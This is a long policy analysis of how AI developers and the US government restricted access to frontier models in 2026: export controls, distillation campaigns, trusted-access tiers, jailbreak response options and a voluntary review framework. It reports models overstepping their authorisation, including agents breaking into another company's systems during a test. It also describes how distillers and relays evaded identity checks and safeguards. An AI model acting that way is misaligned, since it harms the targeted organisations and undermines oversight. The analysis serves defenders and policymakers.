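In its September report, Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, then showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic assessed that one person who thought they were using Kimi was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This person was analysing surveillance footage of a single individual. Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, allegedly relayed requests from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. These cases involved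 Anthropic's Opus models, not Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but they come close to the foreign military use that Lutnick warned about in his letter. Questioning the end users would not have revealed these cases, because they did not know they were using Claude.

People also use accounts that belong to others. Colleagues share logins, and criminals steal API keys, the credentials that let software send requests to a model. A criminal using a stolen key looks like the legitimate company that owns it. In one case in the September report, hackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

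With automated agents, it can be unclear who counts as the user. An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly, often with nobody watching. Suppose an American company's agent checks its software for errors every night, following instructions from an engineer in Boston, and emails the results to a team in Toronto. The answers reach Canadians, although no Canadian sent a request. Anthropic would see only the American company's API key.

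### An illustration: how accurate would a check have to be?

Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 million users, 60 million of whom are foreign persons, and the developer checks all of them. If the check wrongly passes 1% of the foreign persons, it admits 600,000 people whom the order forbids. If it wrongly passes only 0.01%, it still admits 6,000. The June order allowed none, and Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties. To expect at most one such mistake, the developer would need a check that wrongly passes no more than one foreign person in 60 million.

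The check would also reject some US persons. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the 40 million US persons, 400,000 people would lose a service that the order allowed them to keep. A stricter check would let in fewer foreign persons but reject more US persons. Since the order penalized the developer only for letting foreign persons in, the developer had a strong reason to keep making the check stricter, even to the point of switching the model off.

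Adding a second check helps, but less than multiplying the error rates would suggest. If two independent checks each wrongly passed 1% of the people they should block, together they would pass 0.01%. But the checks are no longer independent when someone deliberately tries to evade them, because a person with a complete false identity has a document, a card and a phone number that all match.

The error rate is also an average, and some users are more likely to get through than others. Most of the 600,000 would probably be ordinary people, such as foreign residents with American driving licences. But a foreign intelligence service could put in enough effort to get past nearly any check, so even a very low error rate might not keep out the users the government was most worried about. Requiring the developer to take reasonable steps, rather than to make no mistakes, would have made a partial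 service possible, but skilled evaders could still have got through.

### What a developer could do in a few weeks

With more time, a developer could close the model to everyone and then readmit users as it verified them. It could follow the example of government clouds such as GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud business for American organisations that handle sensitive data. Amazon runs GovCloud in the US with staff who are US citizens, and screens the organisations that open accounts. Each customer then decides which of its people get access, and is responsible for following the export rules.

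A developer copying this approach would probably start with large American companies, because it already has contracts with them and they have lawyers who can check their staff. Individuals with US passports could come next. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum would take longer, because the developer would have to accept more kinds of documents and train people to review them. Cloud companies would need to run the same checks. Products that customers had built on the model would come last, because each customer would first have to identify its own users.

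In June, Anthropic could probably have begun some of this within days. It already had a system for checking identity documents, and could have set it to accept only US passports. That would have restored access for Americans who used Anthropic's own apps and were willing to show a passport, but it would have done little for businesses that reached Fable 5 through a cloud company or an automated tool.

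Few people would go through this for an ordinary chatbot. A defence contractor accepts the paperwork of a government cloud because it can't do its work without one, but a student can switch to another model in a minute. Giving the developer a few weeks or longer to prepare wouldn't stop the thefts and hidden relays described above, which defeat checks on the account holder. Even if every check worked perfectly, the 60 million foreign persons in the illustration would still have no access.

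A developer can identify its foreign employees more easily than its foreign users, but managing their access is harder. The Justice Department advises companies to check only people whose jobs require controlled items. At a carmaker, that might be one engineering team, but at an AI company nearly everyone may work with the newest model, so the check could cover most of the staff. Employment law generally forbids the company from hiring only citizens to avoid the problem, and the export rules do not require it to. The company has to get licences for its foreign employees or keep them away from the model.

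### How well existing limits have worked

AI companies already restrict access by region. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where customers can use its services, and warns that anyone who uses or offers access elsewhere may lose their account. The list includes Afghanistan but not China, Cuba or Belarus. OpenAI does not publish a separate list of excluded countries.

These limits seem to keep out many ordinary users. RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China has helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu develop alternatives. But China's own internet controls also block American chatbots, so OpenAI's list isn't the only reason its products are absent.

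Companies found an easier way around the limits than individuals did. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that businesses from China and other unsupported countries were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore banned any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The Decoder notes that the rule could affect large groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

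The ownership rule gave Anthropic clear grounds to close these accounts, but it still had to find them. Its later reports on distillation show how many it had missed. In February 2026 the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September report gives much higher figures:

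| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, rounds to nearly 200 million. The total is good evidence that users get around regional and ownership limits, but it doesn't show what share of blocked users succeed. Anthropic can count only what it detects, so some of the increase since February may come from better detection. Anthropic also made the attributions itself, and the companies it named are its competitors. Moonshot has denied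 that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits original changes to the model's architecture.

The number of accounts is more revealing than the number of exchanges, because a few thousand accounts can support a large campaign. Anthropic says Alibaba used two main groups of accounts, the first of nearly 5,000, and that Moonshot's relay used 5,380. In the illustration, a check that wrongly passes just 0.01% of foreign persons lets 6,000 through, which is more than the number of accounts in either group. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

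The campaigns also disguised several signals at once. The accounts in Alibaba's first group used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like they came from private homes. When Anthropic banned that group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Much of the use that gets past access limits is harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military or other dangerous uses. The company could not have identified the worrying ones by nationality alone.

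Anthropic has had more success by watching what accounts do. It now looks for signs of distillation, such as tens of thousands of similar questions from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against them all together. It can also demand identity documents from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check. Checking only these accounts affects far fewer people than checking every user.

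Safeguards on the model itself have helped too. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. People familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters in November that protections against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot's work. One said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

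## How can a developer limit access without switching a model off?

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone in June because it had to comply immediately with a rule about nationality. A developer worried that a model could help attackers has more options. It can limit what the model does or who can use it, and most developers do both.

### Two early proposals

In 2022 the AI policy researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, lets people use it through an interface, and controls what they can do with it. All the programmes described below work this way.

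In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams considered what developers should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after people have started using it. They recommended that developers keep control over access, maintain a team for emergencies, and agree with customers beforehand that access may change. They also wanted developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out a common approach.

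Developers have since adopted much of this. Anthropic has a round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports, and OpenAI describes a similar programme of its own in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also tells the security professionals in its verification programme that it may narrow or withdraw their access if it sees them breaking its policies. Developers have made less progress on a shared approach. The industry has draft scales for rating jailbreaks but does not appear to have agreed which restrictions should follow from a rating.

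### Stricter classifiers

The developer can make its classifiers block more requests. Nobody loses the model entirely, and the developer doesn't need to know who its users are. But the classifiers will also block more harmless requests that look dangerous.

Anthropic can limit access without switching a model off by widening the safety margin of an existing classifier, which probably takes hours, or by training a classifier to recognise a new technique, which takes longer. The classifier that blocks Amazon's jailbreak took about two weeks to train.

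Making a classifier more selective is also slow. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's biology block. It first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts to comment on them. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Afterward, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

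Cybersecurity safeguards changed in a similar way. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic estimated that its cyber safeguards would interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session than before. They still redirect requests for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

A developer can also be stricter with some accounts than with others. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Most users avoid the extra refusals, but an attacker with a new account may not look suspicious yet. OpenAI also made the model harder to jailbreak for everyone. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

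### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

Requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag already go to a substitute model. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, but by August biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. A developer that has already built this routing can quickly send more kinds of request to the substitute.

When safeguards switch a task to another model, the user still gets help, though it may be worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

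The substitute also has to stay less dangerous than the model it replaces. Anthropic reports in its figures for *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a hacking test when run without safeguards, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. A developer that always used its newest mid-range model as the substitute would soon be sending risky requests to a model as capable as the one it had restricted. To avoid this, it has to keep an older model running or put safeguards on the substitute too.

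### Disabling one function

Some attacks depend on a particular feature, which the developer can remove while leaving the rest of the model alone. Programmers using Claude through the API could edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. People distilling Claude used this to extract that thinking, so Anthropic removed the option with Fable 5.1.

The change affects only the few customers whose own software depends on the feature. To give them time to adapt, Anthropic first applied it only to API accounts created on or after 1 September 2026, and said it would cover everyone starting with later models. But distillers with older accounts could also keep using the feature until then.

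Disabling a function can prevent an attack only if the attack needs that function. Disabling web browsing may stop a model from attacking websites by itself, but it won't stop a jailbroken model from writing an exploit that someone else uses.

### Limits on volume

A cap on the number of requests per account doesn't affect most people, and a developer can introduce one in hours if its billing system already counts requests. The cap makes distillation harder and slows down anyone testing thousands of prompts to find a jailbreak. It does little to stop someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer.

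An attacker can also open more accounts. With a cap of 100 requests per account per day, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak, instead of roughly 3,500. That would have been more expensive but probably not impossible, given how many accounts Anthropic had already linked to Alibaba. To enforce a cap properly, the developer has to work out which accounts are controlled by the same user.

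### Compulsory data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule lets the company find misuse that its classifiers missed, though it doesn't block any requests. Customers lose access only if they can't let a supplier store their data, for example because of their own confidentiality rules. Retention has to begin before an incident so that the developer has records to search.

In September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud, where Anthropic can still run automated checks, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This could catch a rogue employee, but if the customer itself is the attacker, the automated checks are the only safeguard.

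Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic let eligible customers in its cyber programme keep an existing exemption until the new system was ready. If a new jailbreak appears in the meantime, Anthropic may have no stored conversations from those customers to search.

### Giving people results without the model

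A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without letting them prompt it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. If a product only returns a list of suggested repairs, its users have no way to ask for an exploit.

Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 this way through Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests fixes. A person has to approve each fix. OpenAI has a similar partner programme, in which approved companies build its restricted models into their own security products.

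The developer has to check that nobody can trick the product into passing other instructions to the model, for instance by hiding them in the code it scans. Building such a product takes time, so it makes sense to have one ready before an emergency. It also doesn't help researchers who need to work with the model directly.

### A trusted tier for checked users

Anthropic's main trusted tier for security work is the Cyber Verification Program. It originally had one level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three levels and added its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these rules:

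| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
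| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals go through Anthropic's usual identity check. An organisation must give its registration details and, for Red Team Access, evidence that it does this kind of work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Every organisation must also state that it protects its accounts, because anyone who stole one would get the same reduced safeguards.

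Anthropic also tries to prevent approved customers from passing the model on. By default, they may use it only on their own systems. A firm needs separate approval to serve clients with it, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. This prohibits the most obvious form of hidden use, but Anthropic still has to detect customers who break the rule.

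A separate life sciences programme gives approved researchers access to Mythos models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, and applications were open by November.

OpenAI's scheme started as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company expanded it from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. In August it introduced two levels as part of Daybreak, its security product line. Individuals can apply only for the lower level, Daybreak Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, is for organisations.

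OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits, at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Daybreak Red customers, answered 95.0%.

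Blue made so little difference because it removed the separate filters around the model, but the model itself still refused. OpenAI ran this test on the most advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. It does explain why some defenders are unhappy. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were seeing high refusal rates across the industry. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that some researchers thought Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

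OpenAI has been slow to extend its newest models to the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. On 1 September it said Blue customers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions after a first group of testers. At the end of November, it still applied normal safeguards to Astra for Blue customers unless their organisation had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval in every case. Even Red customers had to apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model announced on 5 November.

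### A closed list of named partners

A developer can use a closed list, giving the model only to those it chooses. Project Glasswing started this way in April. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that other developers, some perhaps less careful, would soon have equally capable models, and that defenders needed a head start.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic figures reported in Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). This suggests that even a short list of partners can do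 a lot of good if it includes the makers of widely used software, although the flaws they find still have to be fixed.

A list of this size is easy to manage in an emergency because the developer knows every organisation on it. But one bad choice gives an attacker the model with few safeguards, which is what US officials feared about the South Korean telecommunications company. The list also leaves out smaller organisations that attackers may target just as often.

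Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later, it put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards it called robust enough but stricter than it wanted.

Anthropic has since moved towards having organisations apply for access. It was still adding Glasswing partners in August, focusing on critical infrastructure. By November it was directing security teams that wanted Mythos 5.2 to the Cyber Verification Program.

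### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and plans to add others later. It can stage access to a whole model or to the model's most dangerous functions.

OpenAI released its Astra model broadly on 3 September but gave only a handful of partners its most advanced cyber functions, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 7 August, it had said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules, and had slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

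Google restricted a whole model, Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September and at first gave access only to a limited group, according to 9to5Google. By mid-November it had also released two other models in the same family, Hydrogen and Neon, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted. Customers without Argon could still use newer Google models.

A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while few people have the model. If Anthropic had given Fable 5 to its Glasswing partners a week early, for example, Amazon might have found the bypass before the public had access. But a small group of friendly testers will miss some of what millions of users find, and a developer can't go back to the first stage without taking the model away from people who already have it.

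### Withholding the model

A developer can also decide not to release a model. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A trusted tier wouldn't have solved this problem. Checking customers protects against people who misuse a model, but OpenAI was worried about what this model might do while working for an honest customer.

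Withholding the model probably did little harm to customers, because nobody had built a product on it yet. OpenAI released two other models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

A model that hasn't been released can still cause damage when its developer uses it internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In response, OpenAI paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Withholding a model also loses much of its value if a competitor releases an equally capable one.

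### The options compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates based on the cases above. They assume that the developer hosts the model itself.

| Option | Who loses access | How fast | What the developer must verify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier | People whose harmless requests look risky | Hours to widen one, weeks to train a precise one | That it catches the known attack | A new jailbreak gets past it |
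| Weaker substitute | Nobody entirely, but some answers get worse | Hours if the routing exists | That the substitute is less dangerous | The classifier misses a request, so the strong model answers |
| Disabling a function | Customers whose software needs it | Hours to days | That the attack depends on it | The attacker finds another way |
| Volume limit | Heavy users | Hours | Which accounts belong together | The attacker opens more accounts or needs few requests |
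| Data retention | Customers who can't allow storage | Weeks, because customers have to agree | That the records are complete | It finds misuse only afterwards |
| Results without the model | People who need to prompt it directly | Weeks or months | That the product can't pass on other instructions | Someone tricks the product |
| Trusted tier | Everyone without approval | Days to weeks per applicant | Identity, purpose and account security | An impostor or thief gets in |
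| Closed list | Everyone not on it | Hours if the list exists | Each organisation | One partner is a bad choice |
| Staged release | Later groups, for a while | Only possible before full release | Who belongs in the first group | Early users miss the problem |
| Withholding | Everyone | At once, but only before release | Nothing about users | The model causes harm inside the company, or a competitor releases a similar one |

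### An exercise: a serious jailbreak at noon

Suppose a researcher contacts a developer at noon with a jailbreak that makes the developer's hosted model write working exploits for many kinds of software. The developer's staff confirm within an hour that the jailbreak works. Nobody has published the technique. The developer sells access to the model directly and through three cloud companies.

The table lists the developer's options from fastest to slowest, assuming the company has prepared. The times are guesses, except those for the shutdown and the new classifier, which are based on what happened to Fable 5.

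| Action | Time needed if prepared | Time needed if unprepared | Harm to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search past conversations and close accounts that used the jailbreak | 1–2 hours | Impossible without records | Very low |
| Cap requests from unverified accounts | 1–2 hours | Days | Low, except for heavy users |
| Send all requests that look like hacking to a weaker model | 2–4 hours | Weeks | Moderate, mostly for security staff and programmers |
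| Disable the model's ability to run code | 2–4 hours | Days | High for customers who rely on it |
| Close the model to everyone outside the trusted tier | About 5 hours | Weeks, because nobody has approval yet | Very high |
| Switch the model off | About 5 hours | About 5 hours | Total |
| Train a classifier for this jailbreak | About 2 weeks | Longer | Low to moderate |

The prepared company can take the first three steps by late afternoon and then ask the researcher to try again. If the jailbreak no longer works, most customers will have noticed little, and the company can train a better classifier over the next two weeks. If it still works, the company can disable code execution or limit access to trusted users. If attackers had already been using the technique, the company might sensibly have started with the most restrictive step and then restored access in stages, as OpenAI did with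 its own research in July.

A developer that hasn't prepared other ways to limit access can either switch the model off or leave it running while it builds a better option. Switching off is the only quick step that needs almost no preparation, so the developer will end up choosing it even when a milder measure would have been enough.

Some of the preparation involves other companies. The three cloud companies must be able to apply the same restrictions, or the attacker can move to one of them. Customers also need to know what their software will receive when the model is restricted, because a program that expects an answer from a weaker model will keep working, while an unexpected error may crash it.

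The trusted tier takes the longest to prepare. Even if Anthropic met its target times, a security team would wait two days after applying for the lowest level of access and at least two weeks for the next. The 26 June exemption for Mythos 5 was possible partly because Anthropic had been vetting Glasswing partners since April.

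## How does the US government influence who gets a new model?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who joins their trusted tiers and partner lists. In 2026 US officials began to influence those choices, usually through requests rather than orders. The closest thing to a formal basis for these requests is the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

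### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests and a voluntary framework. The tests measure how good AI models are at hacking, and a model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

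Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the period instead as a wait before public release.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on the voluntary system. They consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls on Anthropic but has only a supporting role in this system.

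The order gives nobody the power to block a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. A participating developer could release its model on day 31 even if the testers disliked what they found.

But this clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the order did not stop Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from using export controls. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls his June letter a stark contradiction of the order. The letter probably did not contradict the order's text, though it did contradict its spirit.

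The administration had argued for weeks about how strict the order should be. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, while some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release. Trump then cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft. PBS reports that he told journalists he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final text is close to the proposal for first access only.

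### Objections to a wider release of Mythos Preview

Before the order existed, officials had already tried to influence who got a model. Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview from roughly 40 organisations to around 70, or possibly as many as 120 on a broader count. Rowe's *White House Pushes Back on Anthropic Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the company they opposed this.

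The objection does not seem to have lasted, since the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations. But Anthropic was now showing officials its customers' names and waiting for a reaction, although no law required it to. OpenAI did much the same a few weeks later.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to everyone in late June. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

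OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, and that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. In the case of Fable 5, the immediate trigger had been a jailbreak.

OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical", but added that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

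On Friday 26 June OpenAI released Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, to the first group. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the group had roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved customers or only gave feedback on them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. In practice, feedback is the same as approval if the company never adds a customer over an official's objection.

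OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Altman introduced the limited launch with the words "Bad news" in a social media post that the Center for American Progress quotes.

Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The public got access the next day, 13 days after the first customers did. None of this followed the framework in Trump's order, because the agencies had not finished writing it.

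### Who approves the customer lists?

A week later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that such approval was becoming routine. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner that receives a future release. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

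The official was right about the law but left out that OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up because the government asked. The June order also invites officials to help select trusted partners, so they have an acknowledged role in deciding who gets access first, even if the company has the final say.

On 14 July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, as the June order required. The Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA run it with companies that operate critical infrastructure and groups that maintain open-source software. It collects and checks reports of flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models. This part of CNBC's account is weak, because none of those tasks involves controlling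 access to models.

The administration describes this work with software flaws and gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing a model's customers (EIN Presswire, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). According to SC Media, the clearinghouse also cannot make a company fix a flaw (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). A law firm's analysis treats the review of new models as a separate process that the clearinghouse does not alter (The National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). CNBC's source may have confused the clearinghouse with that review, or may have described a plan that the administration never announced.

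Later events also suggest a smaller government role than CNBC's sources predicted. The future of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own partner programmes was unclear from the report, but both companies expanded them in August. In Anthropic's verification programme, the government is involved only in reviewing applications for the highest level.

Opposition among Trump's allies may have held the administration back. David Sacks had defended the June order against Anthropic, but later that month he warned that restricting access to advanced models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He repeated the warning in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

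Critics of the arrangement come from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. In a hypothetical example, the Center for American Progress warns that officials using secret rules could give one political party's organisation early access before an election and refuse the other's. A customer left off the list would have nobody to appeal to, because the company and the government could each say the other had made the decision.

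### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in time for a White House meeting with the major developers on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework. The administration did not publish the framework, the threshold for covered models or the list of trusted partners.

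The order requires the hacking tests to be classified but doesn't require the framework to be secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. A small developer therefore could not tell whether the government would expect to see its next model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more informative but leaves less time to change the model before launch.

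The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which draws on Axios' reporting, adds that open-source models are exempt and that a developer's own employees face limits on using a model while the government reviews it. If the exemption covers open-weight models, the government has given up early testing where it would be most useful, because nobody can recall those models once they are released. The limit on employees could hamper AI companies' own research, because they use their newest models in it.

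### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The White House presented it alongside a new executive order, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The companies promised internal controls that track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

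Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

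The task force has focused mostly on learning about problems early. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders also told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". The warning system might have brought Amazon's findings to the right officials in June without a call between a chief executive and the treasury secretary, but it would not have clarified what those officials could do next.

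On 3 December members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter |
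| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

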